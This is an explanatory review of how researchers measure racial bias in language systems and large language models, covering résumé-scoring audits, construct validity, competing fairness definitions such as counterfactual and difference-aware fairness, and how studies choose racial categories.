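# Methodological gaps in measuring racial bias in natural language processing research

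## What does it take to measure racial bias in a language system?

Natural language processing (NLP) is the field that builds and studies computer systems that handle human language, such as those that translate documents, transcribe speech, filter abusive posts and sort job applications. Researchers who looked for racial bias in these systems have usually found it, according to *A Survey of Race, Racism, and Anti-Racism in NLP* (Field, Waseem and colleagues, 2021). But *Undesirable Biases in NLP* (van der Wal, Bachmann and colleagues, 2022) argues that the methods for measuring bias have serious problems and that it is often unclear what they measure. Both can be right, because a system may be biased even if the study that reports the bias measured something else.

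Language systems take several forms. A text classifier assigns each text to a category, such as toxic or not toxic. Word embeddings represent each word as a list of numbers, so that words with similar uses lie close together. Recent work mostly concerns large language models (LLMs), such as those behind ChatGPT. Developers train a language model to predict the next word in a text. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) explains that "large" refers to the number of parameters, the internal values that training adjusts, which now runs to billions and possibly trillions. Many tasks can be written as a text to continue, so one LLM can do the work of many programs. For example, an employer can paste in a résumé and a job advertisement and request a score out of 100.

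Researchers measure bias by comparing a system's outputs, because they can't observe bias directly. In a counterfactual test, the researcher changes one cue to a person's race, keeps the rest of the input fixed, and checks whether the output changes. For example, an LLM might score a résumé 72 when the name at the top is common among white Americans, and 70 when the researcher replaces it with a name common among Black Americans.

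*Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (2024) reports an experiment in which researchers randomly assigned names to a large sample of résumés for 20 entry-level jobs and had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 score each from 0 to 100. Résumés with Black men's names averaged 0.303 points below those with white men's names. Résumés with Black women's names averaged 0.379 points above those with white men's names and about 0.16 points above those with white women's names. The study would therefore have found a small bias against Black applicants if it had used only men's names, and a small bias in their favor if it had used only women's.

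### From a two-point gap to a finding of bias

Getting from "70 instead of 72" to "the system is biased against Black applicants" takes five inferences:

1. The name signals race. The system must connect the name with a racial group, and with the group the researcher had in mind.
2. Nothing else about the name matters. If the name also suggests an age, a social class or a religion, the two points may belong to that.
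3. The score reflects treatment. Two points matter only if they change what happens to the applicant.
4. The gap is not chance. The same résumé with the same name might get 72 today and 70 tomorrow.
5. The test resembles real use. Employers may give the system other documents, other instructions or another job altogether.

Researchers have long disputed how well names isolate race. Whichever names a test uses, a score gap between a Black name and a white name does not show whether the first lowered the score or the second raised it. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), an audit of AI résumé screening, therefore includes a control résumé with no name. One model, Gemini-fast, scored an underqualified résumé lower with a Black, Hispanic or white name than with none. Another, Claude-fast, scored two well-qualified résumés higher with a name from any of the three groups. In these cases, part of the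 shift came from having a name, whatever race it suggested. Kearns notes a similar effect in mathematics tests, where changing the names in arithmetic problems can drastically shift an LLM's results.

Whether a difference in scores leads to different treatment depends on how the scores are used. Suppose a system scores one applicant 70 and another 72. An employer who interviews everyone above 60 will see both. An employer with one vacancy, whose other applicants all scored 71, will pick the applicant with 72 and reject the one with 70.

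Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2024), in *Do Prevalent Bias Metrics Capture Allocational Harms from LLMs?*, tested whether a common bias measure predicts who gets selected for a job. They had ten LLMs score résumés for four jobs, in pools of eight applicants made up of one man and one woman with names from each of four groups (white, Black, Asian and Hispanic). They then simulated an employer who takes the top-ranked few. For each group, they compared the bias measure, which is the difference in average score from white men, with the difference in the share of applicants selected. The correlation was 0.13, which they treat as none. For the same measure on another task, grading essays by native and non-native writers of English, the correlation was 0.89. They suspect the résumé result comes from how the scores were distributed. Résumé scores bunched at the high end with some extreme outliers, and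 a few outliers can move an average without changing which applicants rank highest.

A measure built on ranks did much better on the résumés, at 0.86. It takes every possible pair of one applicant from each group and computes

RB = *f* − *u*

where *f* is the share of pairs in which the model prefers the applicant from the group under study, and *u* the share in which it prefers the other. If the Black-named résumé comes out ahead in 40 pairs of 100 and behind in 60, RB is −0.2, whether the margins are two points or twenty. Since the simulated employer also selected by rank, a high correlation here is close to what one would expect. The 0.13 is the more telling number, because average gaps are what most hiring audits report.

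Published results can also contradict each other. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* cites two résumé-screening audits of the same version of ChatGPT, one of which found extensive racial and gender bias while the other found neither. The difference could be due to chance, or to different names, jobs or instructions. *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (2025) warns that highly simplified set-ups may predict real outcomes poorly. In its own tests, which are closer to what hiring software does, models rank candidates against a job posting and summarize their résumés.

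### Which race a name can signal

Race is a social construct in the sense that Hanna, Denton and colleagues (2020) describe in *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness*: history and political power produced the categories, which could have been different but still have real material effects. The US census shows how much the method of measuring race matters. Until 1960, interviewers decided which race to record for each person. From then on, people identified their own race, which changed the quantity that the census measured.

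The word "race" also covers several things, which Roth separated in *The multiple dimensions of race* (2016). Self-identified race is the race a person reports, in their own words or by ticking a box. Observed race is the race others take them to be. Reflected race is the race a person believes others take them to be. Smith, Martinez and colleagues repeat Roth's example of Salvador, a restaurant worker in New York, in *Beyond the Boxes, Part 3*. He identifies his race as Puerto Rican. Some Americans see him as Black because of his dark skin and Indigenous features, but he believes they see him as Hispanic because of his accent and name. On the census he ticks White because no option fits.

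Such disagreement is rare in some groups and common in others. *Transition to the new race/ethnicity data collection standards* compares observers' classifications with people's own, using data from the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Observers agreed with 94.0 percent of those who called themselves African American, but with only 31.8 percent of those who called themselves American Indian or Alaska Native. Even researchers who study the difference often blur it. *Socially-assigned race and health* (White, Lawrence and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 18 studies of how others' perception of a person's race relates to health. Most of these studies measured reflected race, by asking people how others usually classify them.

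For the résumé scorer, the relevant dimension is observed race. Its input includes no face and usually no self-description, only cues on the page. Hanna and colleagues list surname, language and accent among the cues to observed race that interaction reveals, and they link this kind of observed race to the study of workplace and housing discrimination. The two-point gap can therefore support a claim about applicants whose names read as Black. This group differs from applicants who identify as Black, many of whom have names that signal no particular race.

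The test also does not change anybody's race. Hanna and colleagues review the objections of some critics who hold that race structures so much of a life that it makes no sense to speak of two people identical except for race. One answer, which they credit to the scholars Sen and Wasow, is to treat race as a bundle of sticks. An experimenter can swap some of the sticks, such as a name, but not the whole bundle. The experiment then measures the effect of the name, and any wider conclusion about race needs further argument.

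### When a difference is a harm

A difference in how a system treats groups is not necessarily wrong. Van der Wal and colleagues give the example of systems that detect heart conditions, which may need to take a patient's sex and race into account. Calling a difference "bias" normally implies that it leaves someone worse off, and *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2022), a review of the computing literature, distinguishes several ways this happens.

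An allocational harm is an unequal distribution of jobs, loans, care or other goods. It occurs if the applicant loses an interview because of the 70. A representational harm comes from stereotyping, demeaning or erasing a group. The review cites a study of online advertising in which searches for Black-identifying first names brought up a greater percentage of ads with the word "arrest" than searches for white-identifying ones. A quality-of-service harm arises when a system works less well for one group than for another. In another study the review cites, speech recognition systems had a word error rate of 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers.

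The kinds overlap. People could lose out on jobs if an employer used a transcription tool with those error rates on video applications. The kinds still need different measurements, because researchers can't assess the ads by counting who gets an interview, or hiring by calculating a word error rate.

### Reliability and validity

Social scientists have long measured constructs, which are things that can't be observed directly, such as intelligence or socioeconomic status. Researchers operationalize a construct by turning it into something a study can record or vary. In the résumé test, the construct is racial bias and the operationalization is a difference between two scores. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) urged computer scientists to distinguish a construct from its operationalization and to test the link between them by checking reliability and construct validity.

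Reliability is a matter of whether similar inputs give similar outputs. Jacobs and Wallach begin with a ruler:

measured height = true height + error

If the errors scatter evenly around zero, the average of many measurements closes in on the true height. Heights on dating websites are another matter. Men overstate theirs more often than women do, and by more, and no amount of averaging removes that. The résumé gap contains error of both sorts:

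observed gap = effect of the racial signal + effect of whatever else the name suggests + noise

Running the test a thousand times reduces noise but does not remove the error caused by the names' associations with things other than race. Adding more names reduces that error only if those associations cancel out.

The usual check is test–retest reliability, which means measuring again later, when the construct should not have changed. Jacobs and Wallach describe a statistical model of teacher effectiveness that gave Tim Clifford, a respected New York teacher with over 26 years' experience, 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. For language systems, it is less obvious what counts as a repeat. Van der Wal and colleagues suggest retraining the model from a different random starting point or rewording the test item. Two instructions with the same meaning ought to produce the same gap between the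 names, but some evidence suggests that bias scores vary with the wording.

A reliable measure can still be wrong. If the scorer returned 72 and 70 every time because one name suggested an older applicant, the test would be repeatable but would not be measuring racial bias. Construct validity is how well a measurement captures the construct it is meant to measure. Jacobs and Wallach argue that it is a matter of degree and divide it into seven aspects, ranging from whether the results look plausible to the consequences of using them. Many disputes about bias concern two of these aspects.

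Convergent validity means that measures of the same thing agree. If the scorer really disadvantages Black applicants, their résumés should also rank lower and fare worse in a simulated round of hiring. Van der Wal and colleagues report that many bias measures that are supposed to have the same target show no positive association with one another. Agreement does not prove that measures are valid, because they can share a flaw. Jacobs and Wallach note that two tools for predicting reoffending would probably agree if both counted arrests as crimes.

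Discriminant validity means that measures of different things differ, except to the extent that those things are related. The standard example of failure is in American health care, where many programs for patients with complex needs estimated need from the cost of past care. Only 18 percent of the patients one such model selected were Black, although the country's racial health disparities suggest the opposite pattern. Black patients had lower past costs than white patients with comparable needs, so the model was partly measuring access to care.

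Van der Wal and colleagues point out that a weak model may fail to follow a test's instructions and give effectively random answers, which do not vary with race. For example, a résumé scorer that assigned scores at random would show no average gap between Black and white names over enough trials, so it could look fairer than one that understood the résumés. A researcher who compares models for bias therefore also needs to know how well each one performs the task.

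Checks of this kind can't settle what the construct should be. Jacobs and Wallach call fairness an essentially contested construct, meaning that people understand it in several ways that can conflict, and argue that many disputes over its formulas are really about values. Two researchers could accept the scores of 72 and 70, and agree that the gap is reliable, but still disagree about whether the scorer is biased, because one counts any difference between the names as bias and the other counts only a difference that keeps Black applicants from getting interviews.

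## What do studies mean by racial bias?

Researchers who report racial bias seldom say which of these views they hold, or even what kind of behavior they have in mind. Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020), in *Language (Technology) is Power*, surveyed 146 papers on bias in NLP systems and found that researchers used the term for very different problems. Three of their examples are:

- Word embeddings place names common among African Americans closer to unpleasant words than they place names common among European Americans.
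- Sentiment analysis systems, which estimate the emotion in a text, give different scores to sentences with Black-associated names and sentences with white-associated names.
- Toxicity detectors rate tweets with features of African American English (AAE), a rule-governed variety of English that many Black Americans use, as more offensive than tweets without those features.

The embeddings and sentiment scores concern the people a text mentions, while the toxicity scores concern the people who wrote it. Blodgett and colleagues draw the same distinction between "racial bias" studies that look for stereotypes in text and those that look for worse performance on language from speakers whom society marks out by race.

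The same change to a system can reduce one kind of racial bias and increase another. Suppose a social media company makes its toxicity filter stricter. The filter removes more posts that stereotype Black people, so readers see fewer stereotypes. If it also removes more harmless posts in African American English, Black users lose more of what they write. A study that measured stereotypes in the remaining posts could correctly report that racial bias had fallen, while a study that measured wrongful removals could correctly report that it had risen.

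Even studies of a single dialect describe different problems. Blodgett and colleagues discuss six papers on African American English (AAE). Four report only that tools such as parsers, which work out the grammar of a sentence, perform worse on AAE. The other two, on toxicity detection, also explain how high toxicity scores could harm AAE speakers by reinforcing a low opinion of the dialect, leading platforms to delete their posts, and pushing them to change how they write.

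### Stated harms and measured harms

Blodgett and colleagues searched the ACL Anthology, the main archive of NLP research, for "bias" or "fairness" in work available before May 2020. They kept papers about social bias in written text and found more by following citations to and from those papers. They then recorded which harms motivated each paper and which harms its technique could measure or reduce. A paper could fall into several categories.

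| Category | Papers with this motivation | Papers with a technique for it |
|---|---|---|
| Allocational harm | 30 | 4 |
| Stereotyping | 50 | 58 |
| Other representational harm | 52 | 43 |
| Questionable correlations | 47 | 42 |
| Vague or unstated | 23 | 0 |
| Surveys, frameworks and meta-analyses | 20 | 20 |

"Questionable correlations" are cases where a system's behavior varies with language typical of a group, such as a sentiment score that changes with the name in a sentence. "Other representational harm" includes differences in how well a system works for different groups, which the previous section treated separately as quality-of-service harm.

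The 23 papers with a vague motivation or none make up 16 percent of the total. A larger share, 32 percent, had no apparent moral motivation. Many of these were about improving system performance, for example by reducing translation errors caused by a skewed training set. That is a reasonable engineering goal, but it doesn't explain why the errors count as bias.

The survey gives no overall rate of mismatch between papers' motives and what they measured. The clearest gap is in allocational harm, which 30 papers named but only four measured or tried to reduce. The lists in the survey's appendix show that just two of those four were among the 30. Of the other 28, six were surveys or similar work, which wouldn't be expected to measure harm. The remaining 22 mentioned jobs, loans or other goods without measuring who got them. One of these, a study of sentiment analysis, opened with unfair loan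 decisions and résumé sorting, then measured whether names changed the intensity of emotion that systems assigned to a sentence. Its result may matter, but linking it to loans would require evidence about how a lender would use the scores.

### Whether definitions have improved

Blodgett and colleagues asked researchers to state which behaviors are harmful, in what ways, to whom and why. Five years later, *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem* (Ghosh and Wilson, 2025) reviewed ten years of papers from the ACL Anthology, the fairness and accountability conference FAccT, and the broader AI conferences NeurIPS and AAAI. Ghosh and Wilson screened 727 abstracts and read 189 papers, including some on image generators.

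Of the 189 papers, 155 (82 percent) did not define bias. In 61 of these, researchers gave only an example of a biased output, and in the other 94 they gave only a formula or a metric, such as the difference between the numbers of men and women in a set of search results. Ghosh and Wilson do not accept a formula as a definition. This rule is strict, but there is a good reason for it, since researchers can use a formula to specify what they computed without explaining why an unequal count is bad. Only three papers defined bias with explicit reference to Blodgett and colleagues, whose survey had by then been cited more than 1,400 times.

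These figures suggest that practice had not improved much, but they can't establish a trend because Blodgett and colleagues coded motivations, whereas Ghosh and Wilson looked for definitions. Ghosh and Wilson also give inconsistent figures for how many of the papers without a definition are recent, with 94 of 155 in the abstract and 74 of 136 in the introduction.

Bhandari (2025), in *On The Conceptualization and Societal Impact of Cross-Cultural Bias*, reviewed 20 papers from 2025 and found somewhat better results. A quarter had no concrete definition of bias, and 45 percent gave clear reasons why the behavior was wrong. However, these papers were about culture, and Bhandari chose them for relevance, stopping once there were enough to analyze. Bhandari's test for a definition was also looser, since a drop in accuracy on non-Western material could count as an operational definition.

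In the 189 papers reviewed by Ghosh and Wilson, gender appears in 151 (79.9 percent) and race or ethnicity in 57 (30.2 percent). Fifty-eight papers study gender alone. The most common explanation is that gender is convenient to study, because large datasets with gender labels already exist. Some researchers therefore treat gender as a running example and leave other biases to future work.

A method for measuring bias may work better for gender than for race. Field and colleagues cite Joseph and Morgan (2020), who found that associations in word embeddings matched people's beliefs about gender more closely than their beliefs about race. A researcher who had validated an embedding test on gender would have had too much confidence in what it showed about race.

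### Which tasks researchers have tested for race

Work on race was also concentrated in a few tasks. Field and colleagues searched the ACL Anthology, as of December 2020, for papers that mentioned race, racial or racism. They found 165 but set aside many that barely engaged with the subject, including 37 that mentioned racism only as a type of abusive language. They sorted the remaining 79 by main task and main goal. The right-hand column below combines the papers that aimed to detect bias with those that aimed to reduce it.

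| Task | Papers | Detect or reduce bias |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive language | 21 | 7 |
| Social science and social media | 20 | 1 |
| Text representations, such as word embeddings | 13 | 11 |
| Text generation | 8 | 6 |
| Education, law, health and other sectors | 7 | 1 |
| Ethics and bias in general | 6 | 2 |
| Core tasks, such as parsing | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 79 | 30 |

Only 30 papers in the archive mainly targeted racial bias in NLP systems, and 11 of those concerned text representations, which are components of other systems. None of the 79 papers dealt with machine translation or with coreference resolution, the task of working out which words refer to the same person. Blodgett and colleagues had found eight papers on bias of any kind in translation and 20 in coreference. Field and colleagues also found nothing on race in summarization or question answering.

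Researchers have since filled several of these gaps. *Bias in News Summarization* (2023) tests summaries of articles about people with Black- and white-associated names. *Evaluation of African American Language Bias in Natural Language Generation* (2023) extends dialect research to systems that produce text, and *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) adds 17,479 AAE tweets, each with a machine translation into Standard American English and back. Other work examines tasks that hardly existed in 2020. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) studies reward models, which score an LLM's answers during training so that the LLM learns which kind people prefer. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) studies LLMs that label text for researchers in place of people. *On the Influence of Gender and Race in Romantic Relationship Prediction* (2024)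 examines how LLMs guess who is dating whom.

Translation has received less attention. Sandoval and colleagues (2023) studied social bias in how systems mistranslate names, but a 2024 paper that Ghosh and Wilson quote still described research on bias in translation as almost exclusively about gender. Research on coreference seems to have changed least, perhaps partly because of the English language. Rudinger, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) point out in *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* that the task in English is closely tied to gender. They could test a system by changing "he" to "she" and checking whether it still linked the pronoun to "the surgeon." No English pronoun marks race, so a racial version of the test would need names or descriptions.

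The number of papers about race has grown, but from a small base. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. Race was a main topic in 254 of them. At the three NLP conferences, it was a main topic in 85 of 14,605 papers, or about 0.6 percent. The number of race-focused papers on AI ethics rose from 17 in 2020 to 69 in 2025, but their share of ethics research stayed between 5 and 7 percent. These are probably undercounts, because a paper that examines race in one of its experiments may not mention it in the abstract. Of the 254 abstracts, 137 refer only to "racial or ethnic minorities" without saying which.

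### When the output should stay the same

A study that specifies whom it is about and what harm it examines still needs a rule for deciding which differences count as bias. The most common rule is invariance, under which the output should not change when race changes. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models (fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule) and found that 32 rewarded models for treating groups alike.

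One simple way to pursue invariance is to hide race from the system. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) shows why this can fail, using a hypothetical insurer that wants to predict accidents. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and also prefer red cars. Members of one racial group prefer red cars too, but are no more aggressive than anyone else. An insurer that ignores race and charges more for red cars will overcharge that group.

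Some invented numbers make the problem easier to see. Let *U* be a driver's aggression, which the insurer can't observe, let *A* be 1 for members of the group and 0 for everyone else, and let *X* be a score for how much the driver likes red cars:

*X* = *U* + 2*A*

A member of the group with an aggression of 3 has a red-car score of 5. An insurer that treats the score as a direct measure of aggression will rate this driver's aggression as 5. A fair estimate in this case requires the insurer to use the driver's race, so that it can subtract the 2 points and recover the true value of 3.

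Kusner and colleagues call a prediction counterfactually fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to a different group. In symbols, with *Ŷ* for the prediction, the condition is that for every possible prediction *y* and every other group *a′*,

P(*Ŷ*<sub>*A*←*a*</sub>(*U*) = *y* | *X* = *x*, *A* = *a*) = P(*Ŷ*<sub>*A*←*a′*</sub>(*U*) = *y* | *X* = *x*, *A* = *a*)

The left side is the chance of prediction *y* for a person with features *x* in group *a*. The right side is the chance for the same person if the group had been *a′*. Checking the condition takes three steps:

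1. Infer the hidden factors from what is known. A red-car score of 5 and membership of the group imply an aggression of 3.
2. Change the group. Set *A* to 0 and leave *U* at 3.
3. Recompute everything that depends on the group. The red-car score falls to 3.

The insurer that uses only the red-car score would now rate the driver 3 instead of 5, so its prediction is unfair. The insurer that corrects for race rates the driver 3 both times.

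The third step separates counterfactual fairness from the counterfactual tests in most studies of language systems. When a researcher changes the name on a résumé, the address, school and work history stay the same. Under Kusner and colleagues' definition, any of these that depend on race would also have to change. A scorer could therefore pass the name test and still fail the counterfactual fairness test. Their test requires someone to specify how race affects everything else, which they acknowledge is a strong assumption.

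A long dispute over kidney medicine shows how much can depend on that assumption. Doctors estimate how well the kidneys filter blood from a patient's age, sex and level of creatinine, a waste product. A widely used American equation from 2009 multiplied the result by 1.159 if the patient was Black, because Black participants in the underlying studies had higher creatinine on average at the same measured kidney function. For two patients of the same age and sex with identical blood tests, the estimate could be 18 if the patient was white and 20.9 if the patient was Black. Patients in the United States could generally start accumulating waiting time for a transplant at 20 or below, so only the white patient would qualify. In 2021 a task force of two American kidney organizations recommended an equation without race.

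An LLM that used the old equation to estimate a patient's kidney function would fail a test that changed the patient's race and kept the blood result the same. Whether it would satisfy counterfactual fairness depends on why the studies found higher creatinine in Black patients. If Black patients have higher creatinine for reasons unrelated to kidney function, the multiplier corrects for that, just as the insurer corrected for red cars. If the difference came from the particular people who took part in the studies, the multiplier makes sick Black patients look healthier than they are.

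### When groups call for different answers

Wang and colleagues object to invariance as a general rule because some questions have different right answers for different groups. In one of their legal examples, a clothing store bans employees from wearing anything on their heads. American law requires employers to make reasonable accommodations for religion, so the store might lawfully forbid a baseball cap but not a hijab. A model that treated the two alike would be wrong about the law.

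Wang and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Zink and colleagues that compared predictions of colorectal cancer risk made with and without race. Medical records capture family history, an important warning sign, less reliably for Black patients, so "no family history" is weaker evidence of low risk for a Black patient than for a white one. The model without race underestimated the risk of Black participants. Adding race put more of them in the high-risk group, which could help them get screened. A test that penalized any change in output with race would have favored the model without race, even though it missed more of Black participants' risk.

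The kidney and cancer examples are compatible. In both, race could either correct an error in the other data or introduce one, and an invariance score doesn't measure which it does.

To test whether models know when to distinguish between groups, Wang and colleagues wrote eight sets of 2,000 questions. In each set, half the questions call for different treatment and half for the same treatment. They compute two scores:

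DiffAware = *a* / *n*

CtxtAware = *a* / (*a* + *w*)

Here *n* is the number of questions where the groups differ, *a* is the number of those the model gets right, and *w* is the number of times it singles out a group when it should treat both alike. Suppose a model correctly answers 600 of the 1,000 questions where groups differ and wrongly singles out a group in 200 of the others. Its DiffAware score, *a*/*n*, is 0.6, and its CtxtAware score, *a*/(*a* + *w*), is 0.75. A model that always treated groups alike would score zero on DiffAware but perfectly on a benchmark that rewarded equal treatment.

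Of ten models tested in late 2024, Gemma-2 9b and GPT-4o did best on popular fairness benchmarks. They scored at least 0.95 there but rarely above 0.75 on the new measures. Instructions to avoid bias usually lowered DiffAware scores. For example, a model that had correctly said that women were overrepresented in an occupation would then say that neither sex was. These models are now old, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems. The more lasting finding is that models that scored well on equal treatment did not necessarily recognize real differences.

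Four of the eight sets are descriptive, with answers that depend on facts such as law or employment statistics, and the other four are normative and depend on values. One normative question is whether there should be a greater effort to recruit Black or white management analysts, or neither. A reader who opposes affirmative action may regard the answer scored as correct as the biased one. Wang and colleagues accept this and advise users to choose the sets that fit their purpose and not to average across them. The scores are also of limited use for research on race because they combine questions about race with questions about gender, religion and other categories. The sets also leave out medical reasons for treating groups differently.

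In *FACT-OR-FAIR*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025) distinguish questions about group statistics from questions about individuals. They collected 19 American statistics, such as income, life expectancy and crime rates. They expect a model to name the correct group when asked which racial group has the highest rate. But they expect it to spread its answers evenly across groups when asked which of four people is least likely to have been involved in a shoplifting incident, because a group average does not establish what an individual did.

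They also prove that accuracy and evenness conflict. If a model answers a share *a* of questions correctly and each question has *k* options, its evenness, on a scale from 0 to 1, can be at most

−[(1 − *a*) log((1 − *a*)/(*k* − 1)) + *a* log *a*] / log *k*

With four racial groups, a model that is right a quarter of the time can reach the maximum evenness score of 1. The highest possible score falls to about 0.31 at 90 percent accuracy and to 0 at 100 percent. But this limit applies to a single set of questions. A model that can tell statistical questions from individual ones could answer the statistical ones accurately and the individual ones evenly, so the proof does not show that a model must give up either accuracy or evenness.

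Their fairness score compares a model's answers about who is most likely to do something with its answers about who is least likely, and a model gets full marks if the two match. This rewards consistency, so a model that named the Black person every time, for both questions, would count as perfectly fair even if its advice led a security guard to wrongly stop a Black customer.

Separating facts from values is also difficult. Huang and colleagues treat crime rates as factual, using FBI records. Kusner and colleagues give arrest records as an example of data that may reflect where police patrol more than who breaks the law. If this is true of a particular dataset, a model that repeats the dataset's ranking matches the records but may be wrong about crime.

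### Whether race can be a cause

All of these standards assume that it makes sense to ask what would happen if a person's race were different. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do with Fair Machine Learning?*, reject the way researchers pose that question in causal models. Their main example is sex, but the argument also applies to race. A causal model like the one in the red-car example treats race as a trait that exists first and then affects other things, such as where a person lives or how employers treat them. It also assumes that a researcher could change any of these links without changing race itself.

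Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that many of the supposed effects of race are part of what race is. Being Black in the United States partly means living with a history of segregated housing and unequal treatment. If one removed all of that from the model, what remained would no longer be what people mean by "race." This supports the objection, mentioned in the previous section, that no two people could be identical except for race.

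Defenders of causal models reply that the models at least make assumptions explicit. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) argues that any mathematical definition of fairness can be studied with a causal model, and that definitions that conflict with the real causes in the data can lead to bad outcomes. Making assumptions explicit is a good answer to someone who doubts a particular link, such as the one between race and creatinine, but it does not fully answer Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, who object to treating race as a separate variable at all.

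As the previous section explained, audits of language systems can avoid the objection by claiming only to measure the effect of a signal such as a name. But an auditor still has to decide what the signal includes. Suppose a résumé lists a degree from Howard University, a historically Black university in Washington. One auditor might treat the degree as a qualification and change only the name, while another treats it as part of the racial signal and changes both. If a system ignores names but scores Howard graduates lower, only the second auditor will report racial bias, although both ran the test correctly.

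## How do studies divide people into races?

An auditor also has to decide which racial groups to compare and who belongs in each. The available data often determine both. Field and colleagues found that research on race in NLP relied heavily on three sources. Nine papers used the same set of tweets, which a statistical model had labeled with groups based on the US census. Eleven took names from a few published lists. Ten used identity terms such as "Black woman," often in a template like "I am a ___."

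None of these sources records how people describe their own race. They suit studies of how a system reacts to observed race, but they can't show how well it works on text written by people of different races. A set of tweets by people who had stated their own race came out in 2018, but later researchers made little use of it.

Field and colleagues also counted the racial categories in each paper and noted how researchers assigned people or text to them. A paper with two schemes counts twice.

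| Groups compared | All schemes | From names | From identity terms | Census-aligned | Self-reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black and white only | 20 | 8 | 2 | 7 | 1 |
| Black, white, Asian and Hispanic | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Some other subset of those four | 8 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| White and non-white | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Other schemes with four or more groups | 13 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Total | 47 | 11 | 10 | 9 | 6 |

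The remaining 11 schemes relied on crowd workers, public records or predictions. The number of groups seems to depend on the method. Five of the six self-reported schemes had at least four groups, while none of the 11 name-based schemes did, probably because adding an option to a survey is easier than finding a set of recognizable names for another group. Very few papers included Native Americans or Pacific Islanders.

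### How researchers justify their categories

When researchers said where their categories came from, they most often cited the US census, frequently without explaining why it suited the study. *An Empirical Analysis of Racial Categories in the Algorithmic Fairness Literature* (Abdu, Pasquetto and Jacobs, 2023) found little more explanation in 60 papers on fairness and race from the first three years of the FAccT conference, 2018 to 2020. Twenty-four of the papers used specific racial categories, in 14 different schemes. The most common scheme, used in 11 papers, was Black and white or close equivalents.

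No paper used the exact census categories. This seems to conflict with Field and colleagues' findings, but the two reviews covered different conferences, and a scheme can follow the census loosely. Seven of the nine "census-aligned" schemes in the table above kept only two of the census groups.

Only nine of the 24 papers gave a reason for their categories. Some researchers kept the categories their data came with. Others used two groups because their algorithm couldn't handle more. One paper reported results for seven groups, then five, then two. It didn't say whether the Asian and Hispanic people missing from the second analysis had been moved into "Other." Only three papers explained what they did with multiracial people. One labeled them "mixed," one put them under "other," and one left them out.

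Abdu and colleagues accept that different settings may call for different groups, but they worry that researchers or companies could pick a scheme that hides discrimination. Suppose a résumé screener selects 50 percent of white applicants, 60 percent of Asian applicants and 40 percent of Black applicants. If equal numbers of Asian and Black people apply, a comparison of white and non-white applicants shows a 50 percent selection rate for both groups.

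In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg had 19 LLMs rate texts that contained different names. Eighteen rated texts with Black names as more aggressive. Seventeen rated people with Asian names as more intelligent, but 18 rated them as less confident and less sociable. Combining Black and Asian names into a single "non-white" group would blend these stereotypes.

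More recent practice is mixed. For *Rethinking Identity in Natural Language Processing* (2026), Muti, Bassignana and Nozza reviewed 202 NLP papers, chosen mainly because "identity" or "identities" appeared in the title or abstract. The largest share treated identity as a fixed demographic label, such as a race, gender or religion. They didn't count racial schemes, so the review can't show whether the two-group comparison has declined. Some new studies use more groups. *Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models in Academic Library Reference Services* (2025) uses six, including people of two or more races. But *Tracing the Latent Threads* (2026) limits its clinical analysis to white, Asian and Black patients because the researchers found only one suitable dataset, which had too few people from other groups.

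### Which census?

"Census categories" is an incomplete description because the official categories keep changing. Hanna and colleagues recount that a 1977 federal directive set out five groups, including Hispanic. A 1997 revision made Hispanic an ethnicity, separate from race, and let people choose more than one race. In 2024, the Office of Management and Budget partly reversed this by combining race and ethnicity in one question, and it also separated "Middle Eastern or North African" from "White" (OMB, 2024). Someone of Lebanese descent would count as white under the 1997 standard but not necessarily under the 2024 one.

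Federal agencies now have until September 2029 to adopt the new standard, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins. The 2030 census may not use it. NPR's *Trump officials propose sweeping changes to the census* (2026) describes a proposal, likely to face legal challenges, to stop asking about race in that census.

The size of a reported gap can depend on whether a study treats Hispanic as a race or an ethnicity. Suppose a screener gives Black applicants an average score of 70. It gives 80 non-Hispanic white applicants an average of 74, and 20 Hispanic applicants who also identify as white an average of 66. If the study treats Hispanic as a separate racial group, the gap between Black and white applicants is 4 points. If it treats Hispanic as an ethnicity, all 100 people count as white, their average is 72.4, and the gap shrinks to 2.4 points.

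### What merging groups can hide

Wu, Lee and colleagues (2024) show how much a broad category can hide in *Not All Asians are the Same*, a study of hostility on Twitter from August 2019 to July 2020. Trained annotators labeled about 10,300 tweets as anti-Asian or not. The researchers used these labels to train a classifier that was about 82 percent accurate, then applied it to the rest of their 2.6 million tweets.

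The classifier flagged 23.0 percent of tweets with Chinese keywords, 20.9 percent with Indian keywords and 2.4 percent with Japanese keywords. The pooled rate of 18.2 percent summarizes the Chinese and Indian tweets reasonably well but is more than seven times the rate for the Japanese ones. The ranking also depends on the measure. Among flagged tweets, those about Japanese people or Japan had a higher average toxicity score (0.35) than those about Chinese people or China (0.28).

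Some of the difference may come from politics. The keywords included the names of countries, and annotators counted negative views of Asia as well as of Asian people. The period covered the Hong Kong protests, India's decision to revoke the special status of Jammu and Kashmir, and the start of the pandemic. The figures therefore don't isolate hostility toward people, but a pooled rate would have made it harder to see how much the groups differed.

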